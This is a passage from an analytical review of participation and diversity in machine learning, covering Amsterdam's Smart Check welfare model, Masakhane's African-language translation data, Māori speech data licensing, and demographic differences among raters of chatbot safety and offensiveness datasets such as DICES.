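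When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* candidates, a recipient in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. Suppose the candidates are a nearby school, a shelter a little further away and a distant pantry in a poor district. A volunteer's model ranks them school, shelter, pantry. A recipient organization's model ranks them pantry, shelter, school, and a staff member's ranks them shelter, pantry, school. The school gets 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 points, the shelter 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the pantry 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Each candidate comes first in one ranking, but the shelter wins because it never comes last. The charity's staff see the combined ranking with an explanation and make the final decision.

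In a test on past donations, the resulting algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making the trips less efficient. Participants trusted it and thought it was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions.

These results show that people without technical training can shape an algorithm in detail, but not that the variety of the participants improved it. The study compared the algorithm with dispatchers who often chose for convenience, and a rule written by one thoughtful employee that took account of poverty and past donations might also have beaten them. The group also wasn't very varied. All but one of the participants were white, and none were people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that staff of the recipient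 organizations could speak for them.

The participants could decide how much travel time should matter compared with poverty, but the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting and combining individual preferences, as WeBuildAI does, is not enough for democratic control of algorithms. Voters in a Borda vote rank only the options on the ballot. If Amsterdam had offered benefit recipients such a vote on how to weigh assets against previous benefits, they could not have used it to say that the city should leave applicants alone.

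### Advising on a design and deciding whether to build

The Participation Council was right to expect trouble, but the case provides little evidence that diverse groups make better decisions about machine learning. According to van der Vliet, everyone on the council opposed the plan, so it is hard to credit its foresight to differences among its members. It seems more important that they were all benefit recipients or people who spoke for them. But De Zwart, who was neither as far as the published accounts show, came to much the same conclusion. The council's specific warning about year of birth was never tested, because the city removed that variable. The model turned out to be biased even without it.

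The advice suggests that people who will bear the consequences of a system ask different questions about it. The bodies that approved Smart Check mostly checked whether the city was building it responsibly, while the council asked whether the benefits justified building it at all. This is a reason to consult affected people during problem formulation, when the city can still decide not to build the system. But it is only one case, and the city did not also consult a panel of residents who had never received welfare, so nobody knows whether they would have objected too.

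An advisory panel could not have stopped the project, however diverse it was. With a veto, even fifteen people with identical backgrounds could have ended it in March 2022. The alderman had the power to stop it, and he used that power 20 months later for a reason the council had already given.

This leaves open whether the council should have had a veto. Its members represented the people who would be investigated, and ending the project earlier would have saved money and spared some applicants a needless investigation. But about 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare, and the council's fifteen members could not be sure they spoke for all of them. Other residents also have an interest in how the city spends its welfare budget. If the council had blocked the model in 2022, caseworkers would have kept screening applicants as before, and the city might never have measured their bias, which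 it did only while developing the model. Van der Vliet was unimpressed by the finding, because her council had always said the existing system was discriminatory. An elected body would normally weigh these interests against each other, but Amsterdam's city council first heard of Smart Check when the model was ready for its pilot.

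## Data collection: African-language translation data

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes the early work of Masakhane, a network that builds translation software for African languages. Speakers of the languages found the texts, trained the models and judged the translations. They had a larger role than the benefit recipients in Amsterdam, whom the city asked to comment on a model that other people were building.

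A translation model learns from sentences paired with their translations. Most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages have few such pairs or none. In May 2020, Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no Wikipedia articles. Researchers were scarce too. In 2018, authors at five major language-technology conferences listed 2,695 affiliations, of which five were African.

### Volunteers as translators, developers and raters

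Within about a year, Masakhane grew to over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Nekoto and colleagues write that translation research needs people who write texts, translate them, select them for a dataset, build models and evaluate the output. Masakhane required no qualifications and assigned no fixed roles. Someone who joined to get teaching material in their own language could follow a tutorial, find a mentor and train a model. In a survey of 37 participants, the largest group were undergraduates, not all of them in computer science.

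Participants knew of sources that an outsider would probably have missed. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a developer access its multilingual records, which were public but hard to reach because they were behind internal tools. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo.

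The network published 46 benchmarks, each a trained model with a score for others to improve on. They covered translation from English into 39 African languages and from French into two more, with a few in the other direction. The 33 contributors chose the languages they cared about, but they trained most of the models on JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, because little other data was available.

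### What speakers found in the translations

Developers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference version. They can calculate it without knowing the language. Masakhane first calculated BLEU on held-out sentences, mostly from JW300, a collection of religious texts. Then 11 volunteers corrected 707 of the models' translations in nine languages within ten days. The source text came from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, so this tested the models outside religious writing. The researchers calculated BLEU again between each model's output and the corrected version.

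| Language | Training examples | BLEU, JW300 | BLEU, corrected survey | BLEU, corrected talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Kiswahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

Someone who corrects a translation starts from the model's wording, so models should normally score higher against corrected translations than against JW300. For Dendi and Luo, they scored far lower, because the volunteers had to rewrite almost everything. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the JW300 score overestimates quality for every language except Yoruba, but their figures show two more exceptions, Kiswahili and (narrowly) Shona. A developer who spoke none of these languages could not have told from the JW300 scores which models worked.

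Igbo and Yoruba had similar amounts of training data and similar JW300 scores, but the Igbo model did much worse on the survey. The researchers attribute this to dialect, because the Igbo training data mixed several varieties and the volunteer had to settle on one. The volunteers also had to agree on whether to borrow an English word for terms such as "data". But some of the gap may come from how strict each volunteer was. Only Hausa had two raters, and their judgements agreed modestly (rank correlation of 0.56).

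The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that participation produces better models than a conventional project with the same resources. It does illustrate complementary knowledge, since eleven Yoruba speakers, however skilled, could have judged only one of the nine languages. Developers who test chatbots in many languages face the same constraint.

### Corpora without a usable sentence

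Developers can get far more text by collecting it from the web and using software to identify the language. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers, many of them from Masakhane, audited 205 single-language corpora from five widely used datasets of such text. They read up to 100 random lines from each corpus.

Fifteen of the corpora had no correct sentences in the sample, and in 87, fewer than half the sentences were usable. Some of the worst text was in African languages, including Lingala, Somali, Tswana and Wolof. In the mC4 dataset, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The auditors also checked the language codes in JW300, which Masakhane itself relied on. Of the 417 codes, 48 stood for sign languages, but the files held ordinary written text, mostly in English or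 Spanish.

The problem was hard to see in averages dominated by large languages. In mC4, 93% of sentences were correct when each language was weighted by its share of the dataset, but only 72% when all languages counted equally. Eight large languages with almost perfect text made up over 63% of the dataset, and developers had mostly tested their methods on languages like these.

The auditors did not always need to speak the language. When Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat part of the work on one dataset, the non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers about 79% of the time on whether a line was correct, with 96% agreement for Bambara and 64% for Turkish. The datasets' creators could therefore have found the worst corpora by reading a hundred lines, and they missed them partly because they did not pay enough attention. Speakers are still needed to find subtler faults. Agreement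 fell to 66% when raters had to distinguish six categories, and those categories did not cover sentences that were unnatural or in the wrong dialect.

Better software only partly solved the problem. A stronger language detector raised the median share of correct text in the noisy corpora from 14% to 44%, but it also discarded more than three quarters of the good sentences.

### The larger collections of 2025 and 2026

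*AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by the University of Pretoria research group Data Science for Social Impact, reports that mislabelling the language of web text remains a problem. The group helped build CommonLID, a benchmark of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, labelled by people who speak them. The biggest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points out of 100 lower on it than specialized language detectors. If software labels a Hausa page as Arabic, anyone looking for Hausa text will miss it, so a better detector can recover text already in the archives.

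Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers start from, recognizes only 28 African languages, and only 0.057% of its pages are labelled as African-language text. The share is low partly because some pages are mislabelled, and partly because crawlers never reached other text or nobody put it online. Data Science for Social Impact, a research group in Pretoria, asked 85 contributors in 19 countries for good websites, and they supplied 700 addresses in 34 languages. In the next crawl, the number of Setswana pages rose by 279% and the archive gained 343,000 African-language pages. The group attributes this growth to its campaign, although some of it might have happened anyway.

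Including existing collections, the group now has 18.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 256 languages. This is less than 1% of what a general-purpose model trains on. Afrikaans and Kiswahili account for about half of it, while 173 of the languages together make up 0.1%.

African teams have also recorded speech on a large scale, which matters for languages that people seldom write. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes the biggest effort, African Next Voices, as a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. The Gates Foundation supports it, and it aims to cover up to twenty languages. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presents the South African part, which has about 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages. For each language, a team of speakers wrote at least 2,000 questions in that language, so that nobody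 would be answering questions translated from English.

The Kenyan part, described in *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026), has another 3,000 hours of speech from about 4,700 speakers of five languages. Native speakers advised on taboos in questions about health. Many contributors were unwilling to give their identity and phone numbers, and the project relied on respected local people to win their trust. More collections are coming, and *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they include dialects and sign languages.

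### Who collects the data and who appears in it

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish the diversity of the people who build a system from the diversity of its data. Either can exist without the other. For example, a study of knee X-rays can include patients of every income and ethnicity regardless of who runs it.

The best-known example of a gap in the data itself is in image recognition. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced where the pictures in two widely used training datasets came from. Of the pictures they could locate, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States, while China and India each supplied about 1% to 2%. They could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, but the rest would have to come from very different places to change the overall pattern.

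Crowdworkers in Hyderabad were asked to find pictures from communities they identified with. A model trained on ImageNet often mistook the Indian bridegrooms in these pictures for chain mail. In a separate test with pictures from the web, a model trained on Open Images recognized bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less reliably than American ones. These errors occurred even though the datasets' creators had tried to encourage diversity. The crowdworkers knew what a local wedding looks like, but they still depended on a search engine to find the pictures.

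The Kenyan speech data shows that local collectors can also under-represent some groups. Wanzare and colleagues wanted equal numbers of men and women, and at least 15% of speakers from each of five age groups. Women made up 41% of speakers and men 48%, and the gender of the rest was not recorded. Among speakers whose age is known, only about 9% were over 40, although the quotas implied at least 45%. Almost two thirds of all contributors had been to college or university. The recording app often failed on old, cheap phones, which probably kept out some poorer and older speakers.

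The teams also decided which dialects to leave out. All of the Kenyan project's Somali recordings are in the dialect that serves as the written standard, and 97% of its Maasai recordings are in one variety. The Bambara speech collection in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025), also part of African Next Voices, is deliberately uniform. The team wanted simple data for a first model, though it acknowledges that a representative dataset would include regional accents and switching between languages. Such a dataset may be of little use to speakers of minor dialects, even though people from their own country made it.

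### Proportional and equal samples

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 training examples, and a minority makes up 5% of the population. Representative diversity means sampling in proportion to the population, with 500 examples from the minority and 9,500 from the majority, while egalitarian diversity means taking 5,000 from each.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) give a formula for the consequences in *Representation Matters*. They approximate the error for a group *g* as

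error = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from that group and n is the total number. The first term shrinks as the developer adds examples from the group itself, and the second shrinks with examples from anyone. The last, δ, is the error that no amount of data removes. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

For example, if δ is 5% for both groups, σ² = 1, p = ½, and one group's data doesn't help with the other (τ = 0), each group's error is 0.05 + 1/√n_g.

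| Sample | Minority examples | Minority error | Majority error | Error in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 500 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 6.20% |
| Lowest total error | 1,231 | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.16% |
| Equal | 5,000 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.41% |

The task is equally hard for both groups here. The minority has a higher error under proportional sampling only because the model trains on 500 examples from the minority and 9,500 from the majority.

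Equal sampling removes the gap but increases the total number of errors. In a population of 100,000, the model would make about 150 fewer errors about the minority and about 370 more about the majority. Equal sampling is the better choice if the developer wants to protect the worst-served group, or if errors do the minority more harm. It is also better for testing each group separately, because a proportional test set of 1,000 people has only 50 from the minority, too few to distinguish an error rate of 6% from one of 10%. A proportional sample is more convenient for estimating rates across the whole population, such as the share of all borrowers who default.

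The proportional sample doesn't give the lowest total error, because the first few hundred extra examples from a small group improve the model more than the same number from a large one. Rolf and colleagues show that when only the groups' sizes differ, the best share for a group is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). In the example this gives the minority 12.3% of the sample, and with p = 1 it would be about 19%. In their experiments on five real datasets, total error was fairly flat across a wide middle range of shares, while the errors for each group could change a lot, so a developer can often help a small group without raising total error much.

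But in some cases the balance hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave trained models a second round of training on samples containing 0% to 100% of a given group. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the second round included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the second round included none of them. The effect was larger when the model's internal representations of the two groups were further apart. In two larger radiology models, balancing by gender or race did little, while balancing by the type or angle of the image added about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The groups were coarse, such as white and non-white, so a smaller ethnic group could still have been affected.

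The balance between languages probably matters, since a model learns little about Tshivenda vocabulary from a sentence in isiZulu. Marivate and colleagues collected about 500 hours for each of five languages and 250 for each of the two others, rather than sampling in proportion to the number of speakers.

### Control of Māori speech data

To get a larger sample from a small group, a developer has to ask more of its members, and they may want a say in how others use their data. Te Hiku Media, a charitable media organization in New Zealand, has tried to secure that say for Māori. It belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the Far North, as the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) notes in a press release.

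By 2017, Te Hiku had digitized thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku worked with a local company to build Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, puts the accuracy of its speech recognition at 92% and repeats a Time magazine report that it beat similar attempts by large technology companies.

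Te Hiku Media issues its tools under a Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship, with terms that vary by tool. For Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recordings that users share. It may use them to improve its own models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revival of the language. Organizations that upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings, and Te Hiku forbids anyone to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. In the licence for its speech-processing service, Te Hiku argues that simply opening its tools and data to everyone would allow Māori to be colonized again, digitally.

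The African Next Voices teams in Kenya and South Africa chose an open licence, CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. The Kenyan team, whose speakers earned about $16 per approved hour of recording, also has a request form and bans using the data for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation. Marivate and colleagues explain that restricted datasets are hard for researchers in poorer countries to obtain, but that communities that provide language data have often had little control over its use. An open licence would let both a student in Nairobi and a foreign company build a speech recognizer without asking permission.

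Te Hiku's approach gives the community the power to refuse, which Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked. The case for this power doesn't depend on accuracy, since Māori could have a right to decide who profits from their language even if a foreign company would build a better speech recognizer. It is less clear who should exercise that right, because the five iwi in the Far North don't include all Māori, and dialects differ. When RNZ set conditions for using broadcast recordings, it ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed, and asked for a review of how well the tools handle dialect.

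## Crowdworker labels: safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Companies that build chatbots pay crowdworkers to read conversations and judge whether the chatbot's replies are safe. Developers use these labels to train filters and to test new versions. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to show whether, for example, older and younger people judge it differently. A team led by Google researchers therefore had more than a hundred people rate the same conversations, and published the individual ratings along with each rater's age, gender and ethnicity (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*).

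### A hundred raters for every conversation

The more balanced part of the dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team aimed for about ten US raters for each combination of three age groups (Generation Z, millennials, and Generation X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Because this design seeks equal numbers from each group, whatever its share of the US population, the average rating doesn't estimate what Americans in general think.

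The team recruited 123 people to each judge all 350 conversations, then removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters were 57 women and 47 men, and almost half belonged to Generation Z. Each of the four ethnic groups had 21 to 25 raters, and another 13 raters were multiracial.

Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. This rule magnifies small errors, so a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions, at random, would label 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The median rating took two minutes, so rating the whole set took about 12 hours, and some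 inattention is likely even among the raters who passed the quality check.

Of the 36,400 ratings, 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure". Google's trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" for 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened for only 4%. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have been enforcing rules that ordinary users don't know or don't care about. If the aim is to apply those rules, a diverse crowd's majority vote can't replace the experts.

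### Age, ethnicity and gender

In one of the conversations, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) chose this example in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* to illustrate how far groups can differ, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

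To find out, they combined the 350 conversations with 990 others and analysed about 101,000 ratings by 252 people in the United States and India. They used a multilevel model, which in simplified form is

rating = average + rater's strictness + conversation's severity + effects of age, ethnicity, gender and education + error.

The researchers included a separate number for each rater's strictness. Without it, one very strict Latino rater who judged hundreds of conversations could make Latino raters in general look strict. The researchers also let effects combine, so the effect of being a South Asian woman could differ from the sum of the effects of being South Asian and being a woman.

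Ethnicity alone made no clear difference, except for a catch-all group of seven people. The model estimated an 89% probability that gender alone makes some difference, but only a 38% probability that the difference is large. Combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so. The model did not include country, so the South Asian result may partly reflect life in India rather than ethnicity.

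Age had a strong effect of its own, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One passage reports about 35% fewer "safe" ratings with each step up in age group, but a figure caption and the discussion say younger raters called more conversations unsafe.

The effect of ethnicity also depended on the content of the conversation. Indigenous raters had an estimated 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts considered it benign, and a 53% chance if experts considered it extremely harmful. For White raters, the gap was only 11 points. But there were just ten Indigenous raters, from peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Mexican Indigenous groups. Allowing for combinations also barely improved the model's overall fit. Homan and colleagues reasonably value the combinations for the patterns they reveal, but those patterns need testing on new raters before anyone relies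 on them.

### What a majority vote does to a minority view

Developers usually turn several ratings into one label by majority vote. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a conversation unsafe. If a developer picks five of them at random, the chance that at least three say "unsafe" is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

If the five raters come from a group in which 60% would call the conversation unsafe, the same calculation gives a 0.68 probability of an "unsafe" label. The label for the same conversation is now usually "unsafe" instead of "safe".

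Hiring more raters doesn't help the minority. With 25 raters, the two chances become about 2% and 85%. A larger panel reports the majority view of its population more reliably, so the choice of population matters more.

Adding a few members of the group to the panel has less effect than one might expect. If the group is a tenth of the population and 30% of the whole population considers the conversation unsafe, then about 27% of people outside the group must also consider it unsafe.

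| Members of the group on a panel of five | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 68% |

A developer who reserves one seat in five for the group doubles its share relative to the population, but the panel still calls the conversation safe four times out of five. The voting rule matters at least as much. If one "unsafe" vote were enough to flag a conversation, five random raters would flag this one 83% of the time. They would also flag many conversations that almost nobody minds, so this rule suits a developer who is much more worried about missing a harm than about giving a needless warning.

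The lynching conversation is a real example of such a gap. Given the share of each group that rated it unsafe in DICES, a majority of five White raters would call it unsafe about a quarter of the time, and a majority of five Black raters would do so more than 80% of the time.

### Insiders and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find more harm in posts about their own group than outsiders do. It used 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the target group and three outsiders, from a pool of 828 US raters, rated how toxic each post would be to that group on a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic).

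Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and in those cases outsiders were more often the ones who saw harm. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. They also saw harm that insiders didn't in many posts about Jewish people. When the two groups disagreed on posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, each was about equally likely to be the one that saw harm.

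Much of the 27.5% figure is due to chance, because two panels of three drawn from the same population would also disagree sometimes. If 30% of people find a post toxic, the majority of a panel of three will find it toxic 22% of the time, and two such panels will disagree 34% of the time. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a real difference between groups, because chance alone would produce about as many errors one way as the other.

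The outsiders' higher ratings complicate the usual argument for diverse raters, that a majority overlooks harm to minorities. A filter trained on outsiders' labels might instead delete harmless posts about Black or gay people, including their own posts. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that outsiders may overestimate harm because Americans have become more sensitive about these groups. They treat the insiders' labels as correct because they think targets of abuse are better placed to recognize it. Measured against those labels, existing moderation tools were right about 64% of the time on average.

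A language model wrote the original posts for an earlier dataset, and another model, GPT-4o, added a comment before and after many of them, so none of the posts came from a real conversation. With the added comments, posts about Muslims, women and Black people that had seemed benign could look toxic, while posts about the other groups tended to look less toxic. The comments also reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. Some apparent differences between groups may therefore come from raters filling in missing context differently.

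### When one person's habits look like a group's

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for demographic differences in four large datasets of offensive or hateful posts and found hardly any. They used a multilevel model like the one Homan and colleagues used, but added more than a hundred text features for each dataset, such as the number of hateful words. Their method pulls small and uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero.

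In POPQUORN, a set of 1,500 Reddit comments with 262 raters, no rater characteristic, including age, gender, ethnicity and education, reliably predicted on its own how offensive a rater would find the average post. The same was true in Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset with 1,385 raters.

An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found significant differences between ethnic and age groups. Maurer and colleagues repeated it to find out why those differences had disappeared. In the original model, which had no term for individual raters, Black raters' scores were 0.183 points higher than the reference group's on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.045. When each rater was given a separate baseline, the difference was almost the same, at 0.187 points, but the standard error was about 3.6 times as large, at 0.160, and the difference was no longer significant.

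This happened because each person had rated about 50 comments. Fifty ratings from one strict person are good evidence of how that person rates, but weak evidence of how anyone else in the same group does. The original model treated the 13,036 ratings almost as if they came from 13,036 people. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the larger error corresponds to only about 1,000 independent ratings. A sample of 262 raters is too small to tell whether a difference of that size is real, so the new analysis doesn't show that Black and White raters judge offensiveness alike.

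Some combinations still mattered. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the scores that older raters gave more than those that younger raters gave. In Measuring Hate Speech, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An average over all older raters would hide both patterns.

But not every surviving combination reflects a real difference between groups of people. One linked Hindu raters to posts full of slang and misspellings. More Hindu raters happened to have received those posts, and they tended to consider them not hateful. To test how stable such results are, Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 raters of an international dataset, D3CODE, into two random halves with a similar make-up. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The only rater characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was how strongly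 a person believed in protecting vulnerable people from harm, which is a moral characteristic rather than a demographic one.

Both this analysis and that of Homan and colleagues found that ethnicity and gender have little reliable effect across all items, but that there are effects for particular combinations of people and content. The two analyses differ mainly on age.

### Predicting one rater's answer

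In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education makes it possible to predict the rater's answer better than from the text alone. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings came from five datasets, including DICES-350, and covered safety, offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographic profile, an identifying number for the rater, or both.

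A rater's demographic profile slightly improved the model's predictions of how known raters would judge new texts. The rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the number brought no further gain. The profile was almost useless for predicting the ratings of people the model had no examples from.

The profile helped with known raters but not with new ones. To explain this, Orlikowski and colleagues divided the known raters into those with a unique profile and those who shared theirs with many others. The gain was concentrated among raters with a unique profile. If only one rater in the data is a Black man over 60 with a doctorate, the profile identifies him, and the model can learn his habits from it. The model had learned almost nothing about how groups judge texts.

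This is strong evidence against using a demographic profile to predict a particular person's ratings, but weaker evidence about whether groups differ. The datasets had only US raters, and the model received broad demographic categories, with no information about political views or experience of abuse. DICES-350 also has only 104 raters from whom a model could learn demographic patterns.

### Why both sets of findings can hold

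The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. In the lynching example, 70% of Black raters said the conversation was "unsafe", but that doesn't mean any given Black rater did, since 7 of the 23 did not. A developer commits the fallacy by hiring one Black rater and treating that person's answer as the Black view. It is equally mistaken to conclude that groups don't differ because their individual members are hard to predict.

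The earlier example, with a group that makes up a tenth of the population, shows how the two findings can both be true. In it, 60% of the group consider the conversation unsafe, compared with 27% of everyone else. Without any information about a rater, the best guess is "safe", which is right 70% of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for group members and "safe" for everyone else is right 72% of the time. Group membership explains slightly less than 5% of the variation in answers. Yet a panel of five group members calls the conversation unsafe 68% of the time, compared with 16% for a random panel of five.

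The shares are even smaller in real datasets. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the disagreement about the same text was associated with each demographic attribute. In DICES, no attribute explained more than 1.7%. The highest share in the three datasets they studied was 6.2%, in D3CODE. Two raters from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two raters from different groups.

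They write an individual's judgement as

*y* = *c* + *d* + *e*,

where *c* is how people in general see the text, *d* is the shift that goes with the rater's demographic profile, and *e* is everything personal or accidental. In an average over *n* raters from one group, the variance of *e* falls from σ² to σ²/*n*, while *d* stays the same. In the example, *d* produces a gap of 33 points between the group and everyone else. If you compare one rater from each side, the standard error of the gap is 66 points, so it is invisible. With 25 raters from each side the standard error falls to 13 points, and the gap is plain.

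A real demographic difference can therefore be of little use for predicting an individual rater's answer. Its effect on a dataset's labels depends on the items. Most conversations in DICES are not about lynching, and for ordinary banter a developer could probably change the ethnic mix of the raters without changing many labels. Maurer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest collecting extra ratings where groups are likely to differ, for instance by having many women of different backgrounds judge posts that contain slurs against women.

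### Language models in place of raters

Hiring a hundred raters is expensive, so researchers have tried telling a language model to answer as a member of a group. The instruction, or persona, might describe a Black woman aged 23 to 45 with a bachelor's degree who lives in Africa. If this worked, a developer could simulate any mix of raters almost for free.

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) built 56 personas from the profiles of people who had labelled tweets as sexist or not, and had four models label 326 English and 366 Spanish tweets. Each model answered six times per tweet, and the researchers took the majority answer. The table gives the share of tweets each model labelled correctly.

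| Model | English, no persona | English, persona | Spanish, no persona | Spanish, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 78% | 81% | 80% |

Personas rarely improved the results and sometimes made them worse. With so few tweets, differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but the results show no general benefit. The test was narrow, though, because it compared the majority vote of simulated raters with a single label for each tweet. A persona that faithfully reproduced a minority's view would have scored lower for doing so.

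Mohammadi and colleagues also attribute only 8% of the variation in the human labels to demographic factors, but this figure is their model's error term and doesn't measure the effect of demographics. They subtracted from 100% the share explained by differences between tweets, raters and languages, whose variances were 33.72, 5.54 and 0.30. The error term in this kind of model has a standard variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, which is 8% of the total of 42.85.

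Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding a demographic profile to an untrained model's prompt had inconsistent effects, and the model still predicted individual raters' labels poorly. But even real profiles are weak predictors of an individual's ratings, so a model could simulate a group well and still fail this test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored simulated raters on groups and whole populations. They prompted nine models, with and without each rater's profile. In one version, the model first estimated how people in general would see the text, then reasoned about whether someone with this profile would be more or less offended before answering. For individual raters, the profile barely raised balanced accuracy, from 58.7% to 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%. For the share of all raters who would find a text offensive, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128,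 and from 0.120 to 0.075 in models that the researchers had also trained for the task.

These gains support the argument about averages, but the simulated crowds were still inaccurate. A mean squared error of 0.128 corresponds to a typical error of 36 percentage points, and 0.075 to one of 27 points. If the true share were 30%, an estimate from five randomly chosen human raters would typically be off by about 20 points. The commercial models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small, so a stronger model might do better. A developer would still need ratings from real members of each group to check.

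### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can record the share of raters who call a conversation unsafe, rather than a single verdict. If 30 out of 100 raters call it unsafe, developers can store 0.3 and train a model to predict that number. Whoever uses the model can then decide that a homework helper for children should avoid anything that at least 10% of people consider unsafe, while a tool for novelists can allow anything up to 50%. If developers store only the majority vote, they set the threshold at 50% for everyone who uses the model.

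*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on learning from disagreement. The oldest approach, from 1979, assumes that each item has one true answer, estimates how often each rater gets it wrong, and gives reliable raters more weight. This suits factual questions, but on questions of offence it can treat a rater with unusual views as a careless one. Newer methods predict each rater's answer separately. One of them, jury learning, lets a developer specify the make-up of an imaginary jury and predicts how its members would vote. Its value depends on how accurately the model predicts the ratings of the groups the jurors come from, and the results of Orlikowski and colleagues give reason to doubt that accuracy when there are few real ratings to learn from.

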